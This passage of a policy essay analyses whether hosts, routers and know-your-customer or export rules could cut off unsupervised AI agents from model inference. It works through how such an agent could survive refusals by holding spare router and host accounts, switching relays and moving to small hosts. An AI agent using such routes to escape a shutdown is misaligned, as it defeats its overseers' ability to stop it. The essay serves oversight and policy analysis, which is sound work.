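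Mistakes add up in the same way. If each host wrongly reports 1% of innocent customers, a router that believed every report would drop almost 10% of its innocent customers. If it waited for reports from two hosts, it would still catch 98.9% of the agents and would wrongly drop only 0.4% of innocent customers. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the hosts' errors are independent and that all ten hosts see the agent. An innocent customer who looks odd to one host will probably look odd to the next. In OpenRouter's pricing example, one host receives nine-tenths of the requests, and a host that receives none of an agent's requests can't report it.

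### Spare accounts and shared decisions

The router is much less able to cut off an agent that has an account elsewhere. If the agent has accounts at *m* routers that decide independently, *r* in the first formula becomes *r*ᵐ. Three routers that each drop 90% of unwanted agents would all drop a given agent only 73% of the time. If each drops half, that falls to 12.5%, and the hosts behind them add almost nothing to the chance of a cutoff.

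A direct account at a host weakens a cutoff even more. Suppose an agent uses one router that drops 90% of unwanted agents and also has an account at one of the ten hosts, which refuses half of unwanted agents. The chance that the agent loses service falls from 90% to about 45%. If it has direct accounts at all ten hosts, the router's decision makes no difference, and the chance is back to 1 in 1,024.

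An OpenRouter outage in August 2025 showed roughly what would happen if a router refused every customer. According to OpenRouter, a database failure took down its whole service, including failover, for about 50 minutes. Customers with no other account lost access to dozens of hosts at once, even if those hosts were working normally, while customers with a second supplier could carry on. OpenRouter advises customers to plan for such outages, and the same planning would also prepare a program for a refusal.

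The first formula assumes that each host decides separately. If all the hosts followed one shared decision, with the same 50% chance of refusing, the second term would be (1 − *r*)*p* instead of (1 − *r*)*p*ⁿ. With *r* = 0.5, the agent would lose service 75% of the time instead of 50.05%, even though no individual host was more likely to refuse. If the hosts followed the shared decision half the time and decided separately otherwise, the agent would lose service about 62.5% of the time.

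Hosts or routers might act together because they received the same police notice, used the same detection software or subscribed to the same list of known agents. If three routers used the same list, an agent with an account at each would lose all three about as often as it would lose a single account, which removes most of the benefit of holding three. The drawback is that a customer listed by mistake would lose every supplier on the same day.

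### How many relays there are, and how good

This model depends heavily on how many routers an agent could turn to, and no full count exists. Starting a router is fairly easy because the software is freely available. Sun and colleagues found 29 open-source projects for running a relay or gateway, and traced working relays to two of them, New API and Sub2API. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) gathered 428 routers to test, buying access to 28 from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and collecting 400 free ones from public communities. An agent looking for another router could therefore choose from hundreds, though some probably share the same suppliers.

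Liu and colleagues found that nine of these routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into the instructions that an agent would carry out. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one took money from a planted crypto wallet. Only about 2% of the routers were caught inserting code, so the risk from a single purchase is low, but an agent that kept changing routers would face that risk again each time. An agent that pays its own costs has more to lose than most customers because its money and credentials may also pass through the router.

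Liu and colleagues also set up weakly protected relays to see who would use them. Help Net Security reports that the relays ended up in other people's routing paths and handled about 2 billion tokens. The traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and in 401 of them the agent ran commands without asking a person to approve each one. The agents' owners had probably never heard of the relays. Unattended agents therefore already reach models through suppliers that neither the owner nor the model's developer chose.

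Other studies checked whether customers get the model they pay for. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained software to recognise 24 models by their answers to 55 questions, then put the questions to ten commercial gateways. When they asked OpenAI directly for GPT-5, the software recognised 97% of the answers as GPT-5's. At the nine gateways that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97% and was below 50% at three. A low share could mean that the gateway had substituted a cheaper model, but changed settings or hidden instructions could also cause it. The researchers separately checked bills for GPT-4o and found that eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied, while the other two overcharged by 8% and 63%.

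In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) more recently tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They compared each relay's answers with official answers to the same questions. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the sample wasn't random, so the link to price is suggestive at best.

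A relay that passed this test could still be cheating. In simulations where a quarter of Astra's answers came from a cheaper OpenAI model, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 pairings of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had changed from acceptable to suspicious or back. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official API counted for the same text. If a relay charged for 60,000 extra tokens in each round, a programming job of 300 rounds would add 18 million tokens to the bill.

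Relays are therefore a poor option for an agent that has to finish long jobs and cover its costs. But an agent that only needs to keep running until a better supplier accepts it could tolerate weaker answers for a while.

These audits mostly cover relays that sell closed models, and the developers of those models can still cut off access. A relay that sells Claude needs an account with Anthropic or a cloud company that resells the model, so hundreds of relays may depend on a few suppliers. Relays selling open-weight models can buy from any host that carries them and switch to another if one refuses.

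A host that traces an unwanted agent to a relay can ask the relay to cut it off, but the relay may itself be breaking the host's terms. Wang and Tian point out that a gateway writes its own records of where it sent each request, so the host would have to trust a business that may be misreporting its models and its bills. Closing the relay's account is simpler, but it cuts off everyone buying through that account, including people who did nothing wrong. The host is more likely to accept that for an unauthorised reseller than for OpenRouter. If the relay has accounts elsewhere, it stays in business, and its customers, including the agent, may have only a short interruption.

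## How concentrated hosted open-weight traffic is

An agent's request for an open-weight model must reach a machine that runs the model, however many relays the agent can find. If three hosts owned most of those machines, asking those three companies might seem enough to stop an agent population. Much of the public evidence on hosts' market shares comes from OpenRouter's traffic.

### The OpenRouter study

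In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied metadata for billions of requests, totaling more than 100 trillion tokens, that passed through OpenRouter over about two years. Most of the analysis covers the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Each record included the time, the model, the host, the token counts and whether the request involved tool calls, but none of the text. To find out what people used models for, the researchers relied on category labels that OpenRouter's software had assigned to about 0.25% of prompts.

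Open-weight models' share of tokens grew over the year to about a third. Much of the growth came from Chinese developers, whose open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13.0% over the year, compared with 13.7% for open-weight models from other countries. DeepSeek was the largest open-weight developer by tokens, with 14.37 trillion, more than Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Mistral combined, but its lead was shrinking. Two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of all open-weight tokens in late 2024, but a year later no single model accounted for more than a quarter.

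The paper counts more than 300 models and over 60 hosts on OpenRouter, while the web version of the study has over 70 hosts.

The shares above belong to developers, who have no say over the customers of other hosts.

### Traffic in 2026

*State of AI*, a short article by Aubakirova and Midha (2025) announcing the study, reported that OpenRouter was handling more than a trillion tokens a day. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 210 trillion tokens for the week to 22 November 2026, or about 30 trillion a day, up from 7.18 trillion for the week to 24 November 2025. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and those six accounted for 53% of all tokens.

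The open-weight share has risen too, though every source measures it differently. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's analysis from June, puts it at 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens, counting only models named in the data. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens on a second router, Vercel's AI Gateway, passed half for the first time in August, reaching 56%. The average price per token there fell by 23.2%.

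Mozilla's July estimate is the outlier: open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI usage and only 4% of revenue. It may be more accurate than router data for AI use as a whole, because router users are already comparing prices and are more likely than most people to choose a cheap open model.

### The split by host

Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), a third-party tracker, gives the most recent split of traffic by host, with open and closed models combined. The table shows some of the larger sellers of open-weight models, and a few that grew quickly, on two days three months apart. For hosts missing from the tracker's November top fifteen, the table gives the most traffic they could have handled.

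| Host | 26 August 2026, trillion tokens | 27 November 2026, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 1.61 | under 0.62 |
| Tencent | 1.03 | 4.59 |
| Nvidia | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek | 0.88 | 6.16 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 0.58 | under 0.62 |
| Novita | 0.57 | under 0.62 |
| DeepInfra | 0.53 | 2.70 |
| Wafer | 0.03 | 1.88 |
| InferenceNet | none observed | 0.69 |

In November DeepSeek had 16.7% of all OpenRouter tokens, Tencent 12.5%, DeepInfra 7.8% and Wafer 5.3%. These shares can change quickly. Wafer's traffic grew about 65-fold in three months. Vantage also reports that Tencent's share fell by 34.1 percentage points in the week to 27 November, so it must have been about 47% a week earlier. Part of that drop may be a measurement error, because the same figures imply that OpenRouter handled about 52 trillion tokens on the earlier day, far above the average of 30 trillion a day that Yicai reports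 for that week.

Some hosts on the list are developers selling their own models, and others sell whatever models are popular. In a 2026 snapshot, OpenRouter's *Providers* shows one model each for DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, 69 for Novita and 73 for DeepInfra. An agent that loses its DeepInfra account loses access to dozens of models at once, though it can buy most of them elsewhere.

A popular developer may not handle most of the traffic for its own models. In Yicai's data, the two leading models, both DeepSeek's, averaged 11.5 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's own service handled 6.16 trillion on 27 November, after its traffic had more than tripled in a week. Unless demand for the two models collapsed in those few days, other hosts carried nearly half of their traffic, and probably a larger share the week before.

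### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the sellers in a market:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal sellers score 100. Squaring gives large sellers most of the weight. Suppose seven hosts have shares of 40, 20, 15, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent:

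1,600 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 2,400

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score, here about four. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, so this market would count as highly concentrated.

OpenRouter's actual hosts have a much lower index. Vantage lists tokens for 82 hosts on 26 August. An estimate for open-weight models can exclude OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell mainly closed models on OpenRouter, and an entry called Stealth, which covers models whose developers stay anonymous. The remaining 73 hosts handled 10.4 trillion tokens and have an index of about 680, the same as fifteen hosts of equal size would have. The top three handled 35% of the traffic. The estimate is crude because Amazon and Microsoft also sell open-weight models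 and some of the remaining hosts sell closed ones.

The index for all of OpenRouter's traffic on 27 November is between about 600 and 650. If Tencent really had 47% of traffic a week earlier, its share alone would have added about 2,200 to the index. So the market can go from looking highly concentrated to looking competitive within a week, even with the same companies in it.

The index is a poor guide to whether hosts can shut an agent off, because it doesn't measure how many companies would have to refuse it. In the seven-host example, the top three hold 75% of traffic. If all three refuse an agent, it can still buy from the other four, provided one of them sells a suitable model and has spare capacity. Stopping it takes refusals from all seven. If one host had 99% of the market and another had 1%, the index would be 9,802, close to a monopoly, but both hosts would still have to refuse.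 Fifty equal hosts would score only 200, yet if one company owned them all, it could stop the agent by itself.

Market share matters on the first day of a cutoff. If agents are spread across hosts in the same way as other customers, the top three in the example would interrupt three-quarters of them. Some of those agents would stop because they have no second account or router. The largest hosts are also likely to receive the most agent traffic, which gives them the best chance of recognising a population of agents early. After the first day, the cutoff's effect depends on how many hosts haven't refused to serve the agents and how much spare capacity those hosts have.

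### How much inference agents would need

Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests on OpenRouter routinely contained more than 20,000 input tokens in 2025. An agent that sends a thousand requests of that size a day, or one every 86 seconds, uses 20 million tokens a day, and a thousand such agents use 20 billion.

That volume would have been 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025, enough to show up in a weekly chart. OpenRouter now handles 30 trillion tokens a day, so the same volume would be less than 0.07%. It would take 30,000 agents to reach 2%.

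A thousand agents might stand out more at a single host, depending on which one they chose. They would add about 0.3% to DeepSeek's OpenRouter traffic on 27 November. But on 26 August, 36 of the 82 hosts each handled less than 20 billion OpenRouter tokens, so the same agents arriving all at once would have more than doubled the traffic OpenRouter sent to any of those 36. A small host would notice the increase, if only because its machines slowed down, but it might take the agents for a new customer.

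The August figures also allow a rough estimate of how many agents small hosts could serve. Of the 73 hosts left after excluding sellers of closed models, the top twenty carried about 90% of the tokens. The other 53 together handled about a trillion tokens a day. If the top twenty all refused to serve a population of agents, and each of the other 53 could take on 10% more traffic, those 53 could serve about 5,000 agents. Serving 50,000 would require them to double their traffic, so most of the agents would have to slow down or wait.

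A million agents would need 20 trillion tokens a day, two-thirds of the traffic OpenRouter now carries. At that scale, the large hosts' share would matter a great deal, because small hosts couldn't absorb the agents if the large ones refused to serve them. That limit may not last, since hosts can grow quickly. Wafer added nearly two trillion tokens a day of OpenRouter traffic in three months, as much as 90,000 agents would use.

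### What router data leave out

All these figures cover only traffic that passes through a router. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that organisations run on their own premises, and consumer apps. The data also exclude what hosts sell directly to customers, which may be the largest omission.

*How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) has the best evidence on direct sales, tracking what the hosts Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI disclose. Fireworks announced at its first company conference, in November, that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customers had adapted. That is more than OpenRouter's daily average for all models and hosts, and it covers only part of Fireworks' business. Lambert expected the company's total to be well above 100 trillion tokens a day. Fireworks was not in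 Vantage's top fifteen on 27 November, so it handled less than 0.62 trillion tokens from OpenRouter that day, under 2% of its volume on adapted models alone.

A host with a small share of OpenRouter's traffic may be one of the largest in the business, so Vantage's data on OpenRouter's customers can't stand in for the whole market. Models adapted privately for one company differ from those an agent would buy access to, since a stranger with a new API key normally can't use them. But the hardware and staff behind them could also serve published models, so Fireworks' capacity is relevant even if its current customers are mostly businesses with contracts.

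Traffic through developers' own APIs is harder to measure. Aubakirova and Midha put OpenAI's API traffic at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in 2025, more than eight times OpenRouter's total at the time. OpenAI's models are mostly closed, so this figure is only a rough indication of how much traffic can bypass routers. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also sell directly, so their OpenRouter traffic is only a minimum for their total.

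Even less data is available for the large clouds. Lambert thinks Amazon and Microsoft probably serve a lot of open-weight traffic, but he has not seen either break down its usage by type of model. Liao, a commentator, argues in *China AI System #4* that foreign demand for Chinese models likely runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but this is an inference not backed by measured volumes. If it is right, these three American companies might have more control over Chinese open-weight models than any router data suggest.

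Reported sales don't include self-hosted use. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that people self-host small models more often than large ones, so total use of small models could be growing even though their share on OpenRouter is falling. Sales figures probably miss less of the use of the strongest open-weight models, because so few people own the hardware to run them.

### Twenty-six listings for one model

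An agent that needs a particular level of ability can't use every host. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-comparison site ModelIndex, listed 26 providers for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 5 October 2026, less than twelve weeks after the model's release. If each of 26 hosts independently had a 90% chance of refusing an agent, the chance that all of them would refuse it would be only 6.5%. For a 90% chance that all of them would refuse, each host would need a 99.6% chance of refusing.

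The listings differed widely in speed and availability, however. Relace's service produced 150 tokens a second but was available only 90.1% of the time. InferenceNet was almost always available but took 57.9 seconds to begin an answer and then produced seven tokens a second. Including the initial wait, an answer of 400 tokens, about the average on OpenRouter in 2025, would take nearly two minutes. An agent making one request at a time could keep running, but it would complete about 750 requests a day, fewer than the thousand assumed above.

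Moonshot AI was the only host of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, when it launched the model on 23 October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) then listed two providers, one standard and one fast, both run by Moonshot. At that point, Moonshot could have cut off any of the model's users without another host's cooperation. It published the weights in early November, and by 10 November Fireworks was also selling access to the model.

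The model's size limits how many hosts will offer it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A host needs at least that much hardware to serve its first customer, and several times as much to serve many customers quickly. A hobbyist can't afford that, but it is an ordinary expense for a company that rents chips by the thousand. Kimi K3 attracted 26 listings despite similar costs.

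### Shared suppliers

The number of listings can exceed the number of companies that would have to act. ModelIndex counted Moonshot's two services as two providers. In Vantage's list, Google and Amazon each appear twice, and one of the 103 entries is called FakeProvider, presumably left over from a test.

Different companies can also sell the output of the same machines. Microsoft offers Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Foundry platform, but Fireworks runs the inference (Microsoft, 2026). A customer whose Fireworks account was closed could open one at Microsoft, and its requests would still run on Fireworks' hardware. Fireworks could catch a known agent through either seller if it screened the text of all requests for the agent's files, but if it only closed accounts, it might not realise that Microsoft's new customer was the one it had removed.

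Many hosts rent their chips from GPU clouds, companies that lease out the graphics processors (GPUs) most hosts use for inference. CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius are GPU clouds that also sell inference under their own names. Hosts have no general duty to say where they rent, and a router's list shows who sells an answer but not who owns the machine that produced it. So nobody outside the industry can tell from these lists whether 26 hosts depend on 20 clouds or on 4.

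Suppose 12 of the 26 hosts rent from one cloud, and its lease requires them to follow the cloud's decision on every agent reported to it. There would then be 15 independent decisions instead of 26. If each still had a 90% chance of being a refusal to serve the agent, the chance of a complete cutoff would rise from 6.5% to about 21%.

A cloud provider can press the hosts that rent its machines in this way, but it would struggle to stop an agent directly, because it leases whole machines and normally can't see the requests or the host's customer list. If a host ignored the pressure, the provider could only shut down that host's machines, which would also cut off every other customer using them. Few providers would do that to a paying host over one agent, though they might if the host was serving many agents and refused to discuss it.

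### Who uses open-weight models lawfully

The great majority of this traffic is unrelated to runaway agents. In 2025, about 52% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter went to roleplay, which includes interactive fiction, games and chats with invented characters, and another 15–20% went to programming. For Chinese open-weight models, 33% went to roleplay and 39% to programming and technology. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open-weight models for roleplay partly because these models filter less. More than five million developers used OpenRouter, and more than half of its usage came from outside the United States.

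Businesses also rely on these models. Lambert reports that Fireworks handles 40 trillion tokens a day on models that customers have adapted to their own work. Microsoft offers Kimi K3.1 Pro to developers who build on Azure, its cloud, and handles deployment and governance for enterprises. Its announcement cites Moonshot AI's reported improvements in coding and financial research.

A company that has adapted an open-weight model to its own data and built products around it can change hosts much more easily than it can change models. It can take its version to another host, but to change models it would have to repeat the adaptation and test every product again. An agent that uses the published version of a model has none of this work to redo, so it can change models almost as easily as hosts.

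## Whether know-your-customer rules reach buyers of inference

SiliconFlow scans its customers' faces because Chinese law requires it to know who they are. American hosts such as DeepInfra and Together AI ask only for an email address and a payment method, and no US law requires them to check an identity document. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies that might have changed this. The rule targeted people who rent computers, and a few words in a definition determine whether it would also have covered people who only buy a model's output.

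### The 2024 proposal

The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls. It covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out servers where customers store data and run their own software. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, using them for attacks and moving quickly to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were, so a court order might not reveal the hackers' identities. An agent that moves to a new host after each refusal poses much the same problem.

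President Trump called for the rule in E.O. 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, and President Biden did so again in E.O. 14110, signed in October 2023. Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The proposed rule therefore covers only foreign customers. The same powers would not support a rule about an American who leaves an agent running on a US server.

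The proposal has four main parts:

- A US provider must verify the identity of any foreign person who opens or keeps an account. E.O. 13984 lists the records it has in mind, including name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and the network addresses from which the customer connects.
- The provider must make sure that its foreign resellers verify their own foreign customers.
- The provider must report to Commerce when a foreign person uses its machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Foreign resellers have to report such training too, and the provider must stop supplying any that don't.
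- Commerce may order providers to refuse or restrict the accounts of a foreign person with a pattern of using American servers for malicious hacking, or of people in a country where many do so.

The Commerce Department's power to order providers to refuse service comes closest to a shutdown order, since one decision would bind every American provider. But the department would first have to investigate and name a foreign person or country, and with a population of agents there may be neither to name.

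A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so Americans would have had to answer some questions too. BIS planned to consider a provider's size and risk, and to exempt providers with a good enough programme against abuse. When it first asked for views, in 2021, it received 21 comments. Commenters reported that cloud companies had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method, much as hosts do now.

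Commerce took comments on the full proposal until 29 April 2024 but appears never to have issued a final rule, so none of the proposed requirements bind hosts. In January 2025, Trump revoked E.O. 14110, which had instructed Commerce to propose the reseller duties and training reports. His own earlier E.O. 13984 remains in effect, so Commerce could still finalize the customer identification requirements.

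### Three customers and one phrase

The proposal takes its definition of IaaS from E.O. 13984. The service must provide processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, and the customer must be able to run "software that is not predefined", including operating systems and applications. Free trials and services that the provider partly manages also count.

Many companies in this business sell several products side by side, and the definition treats their customers differently.

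| Customer | Who chooses the software | Would the 2024 definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a bare GPU server | The customer | Yes |
| Runs its own model on a managed endpoint | Partly the customer, partly the host | Probably, if it supplies a program; arguable, if it supplies only weights |
| Buys tokens from a model on the host's list | The host | No, on an ordinary reading |

The company with the bare server can install anything it likes, from the operating system up, so there is nothing to argue about.

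A company with its own model can pay a host for a managed endpoint, an API address backed by machines that the host maintains. Some hosts let the customer supply a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. In that case the customer has chosen the software, and the host's help with maintenance makes no difference. If the customer uploads only weights, the host's software loads and runs them. The host could argue that weights are data rather than software because they are a file of numbers. The government could answer that the host did not define in advance what the model would do. A lot of business, including much of Fireworks', would depend on the outcome.

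A customer buying tokens picks a model from a list and sends it text. The host has already chosen the weights and the program that runs them. If the text contains code, the host's machines feed it to the model but don't execute it. If the host also sells a code sandbox, a small isolated computer on which a model can run the programs it writes, the customer can run software that nobody predefined, and the sandbox at least looks like IaaS. Whether the rule covers an account could therefore depend on whether the customer has switched on the sandbox.

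Industry objected that the definition had no coherent scope, and these cases support that objection. BIS found in the 2021 comments that many people wanted the broadest possible reading, to catch as many hackers as possible, while others wanted a narrow one that left out the more finished cloud services. BIS's own commentary counted content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, although a basic customer of such a network runs no software there. An official who read the definition that broadly might also have applied it to tokens, but a host would have had the better argument for refusing.

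### What the proposal would have caught

An agent like the shop's email assistant rents a server as well as buying tokens. Even a small virtual server that costs $5 a month is plainly IaaS, so under the proposal the company renting it out would have had to identify a foreign owner. This would have helped with switching off the server, the most direct of eggsyntax's four routes, but it would not have changed the inference side.

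The duty to identify customers also may not extend past the host. The proposal defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person who uses an account with an American provider to supply IaaS to someone else. If a host in Singapore rents GPUs from an American cloud and sells tokens, the cloud would have to identify the host. But if tokens aren't IaaS, the host isn't a reseller and wouldn't have to identify its customers. The duty to report training wouldn't cover agents that only buy inference, since they don't train anything.

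### The remote access rule of November 2026

In November 2026, Commerce addressed rented computing again, this time through export controls. BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on advanced American chips. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented.

The rule departs from BIS's earlier position. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant that hardware, software or controlled technology left the country, and a foreigner who logged in to a remote machine received only the results of the computation. A Chinese company that couldn't import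 a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing that position without overturning it. Logging in is still not an export in itself, and the rule instead regulates the supply of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new section, 15 CFR 744.24, took effect on 19 November. Under it, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies.

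Those companies are the ones with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. So a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. Country Group D:5 has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The data centre can be anywhere that American export rules apply.

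"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed that the export rules already used. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing chips between buildings. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator can't avoid it by buying chips for a permitted purpose and changing the purpose later. Operators whose data centres were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Six months earlier, guidance from BIS (2026) had let bona fide operators keep using their chips "until further notice".

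*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed on their shipments. The remote access limit exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

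A large gap remains because Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. Export controls apply when a chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad, so they don't cover a chip that stays in the United States, whoever uses it.

### The threshold in chips and agents

TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

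989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A newer B200 is more than twice as fast, and about 330 of those reach the limit.

A small agent population needs far less. The thousand agents in the earlier example, which use 20 million tokens a day each, together use about 230,000 tokens a second. DeepSeek's figures for its own service in early 2025 work out to about 5,000 tokens a second per chip, counting input and output together. At that rate, the thousand agents need 46 chips.

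| Use | H100s needed | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro at half a byte per parameter | 18 | 2% |
| 1,000 agents | 46 | 6% |
| 16,000 agents | about 740 | 98% |

These numbers are rough because DeepSeek's model had about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its service reused a lot of earlier calculations. If a larger model ran at only 1,000 tokens a second per chip, a thousand agents would need about 230 chips, still less than a third of the limit. They would come that close only if they bought all their computing from one data centre or a linked group.

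The limit is high because Commerce wanted to catch companies that rent chips by the thousand. According to Johnson, the rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models. A limit low enough to cover a thousand agents would also cover a medium-sized Chinese company's customer-service department.

### Tokens under the remote access rule

It is also unclear how the limit would apply to a host that sells tokens. The computing power available to a company that leases 1,000 H100s is easy to calculate (15.8 million TPP), but a company that buys tokens shares every chip with other customers and uses it for a few seconds at a time.

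If every chip that might serve a Chinese customer counts toward the limit, a host abroad with 800 H100s and a single Chinese customer would exceed it, which seems absurd. If only the share of the machines' work done for Chinese companies counts, those companies would have to buy about 330 billion tokens a day from one site to reach the limit, assuming 5,000 tokens a second per chip. That is 1% of OpenRouter's traffic. A few large hosts might sell that much, but most never would.

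The aim that Johnson quotes suggests that Commerce wasn't thinking about tokens. But the exemption for recommendation systems is weak evidence that the rule covers running models as well as training them. Companies train recommendation systems, but they also run them all day to choose what each visitor sees, and there would be less reason to exempt them from a rule that covered only training.

Even if tokens do count, the customer checks required by the rule would not necessarily reveal whether anyone is in charge of an agent. A data centre has to perform "robust due diligence" on its customers, including who owns or controls them directly or indirectly. This is a know-your-customer duty, and a host that owns controlled chips abroad may decide to ask every business customer where its parent company is. But the duty serves to separate Chinese companies from others. If an agent's absent owner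 lives in Toronto, a host could establish that there is no Chinese parent without learning that nobody is in charge of the agent.

An earlier chip rule comes a little closer to covering buyers of inference. Under terms in the Federal Register from January 2026, a buyer in China that receives certain chips under licence must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. If the buyer is a host, this might cover customers who buy tokens as well as tenants who rent whole machines. But the condition again concerns prohibited parties, and no list of those includes unsupervised agents.

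The US government can also restrict closed models through export controls, which are less precise than know-your-customer rules. In June 2026, an export control directive about foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to suspend two closed models (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Such an order depends on the model having a single supplier, and a popular open-weight model may have 26 suppliers.

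### Identification duties in China, the EU and the UK

China goes furthest of the large jurisdictions. Its Cybersecurity Law requires real names for internet access and for services that publish information or carry messages. Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers of AI-generated content to authenticate users by phone number, identity number or company registration code before letting them publish. Chinese phone companies register numbers under real names, so even a phone number is usually enough to identify a person. Neither law was written with API customers in mind, but SiliconFlow checks their identities, and a host that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator has little reason to test whether the rules cover them.

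The European Union has no equivalent rule for hosts. The AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models and on organisations that deploy AI systems, but it doesn't require a host to identify who buys its tokens. EU tax rules make sellers of digital services keep evidence of the country where a consumer lives, such as a billing address. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, does require identity checks in another part of the internet, by making the registries that sell domain names verify who registers them.

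The United Kingdom doesn't appear to have such a duty either. Its Online Safety Act requires some services to check users' ages, but they can do that without learning anyone's name.

American hosts must obey sanctions law, which forbids them to serve people on the government's lists. That gives them a reason to check customers' names against the lists, but it doesn't require them to verify that a name is real, so a customer who signs up under a false name such as "J. Smith" will pass.

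### Extending the duty to inference

The most direct way to cover inference would be to finalize the 2024 rule with a wider definition that includes running a model for a customer. Some commenters in 2021 wanted the definition to be as broad as possible, and BIS reports that commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, not just foreign ones.

Commerce might have trouble doing this alone. The emergency powers act doesn't let the president regulate trade in "information or informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. A host could argue that a model's answers are information. That argument might well fail, because identifying a customer is much milder than banning a service, but a new statute would avoid it and could cover Americans too. Nanos and colleagues list the Remote Access Security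 Act among the pending bills. It would let Commerce control remote access to computing itself, rather than the delivery of chips, but like the existing rules it applies to foreigners.

A new law would also have to cover routers. If it applied only to hosts, each host would verify OpenRouter's identity and learn nothing about the customers behind the pooled account. The reseller duty in the 2024 proposal could address this by requiring hosts to refuse any router that didn't verify its own customers, and routers to refuse any relay that didn't do the same. Unauthorised relays would have difficulty complying, since many of them exist to serve people who can't or won't open an account with the official supplier.

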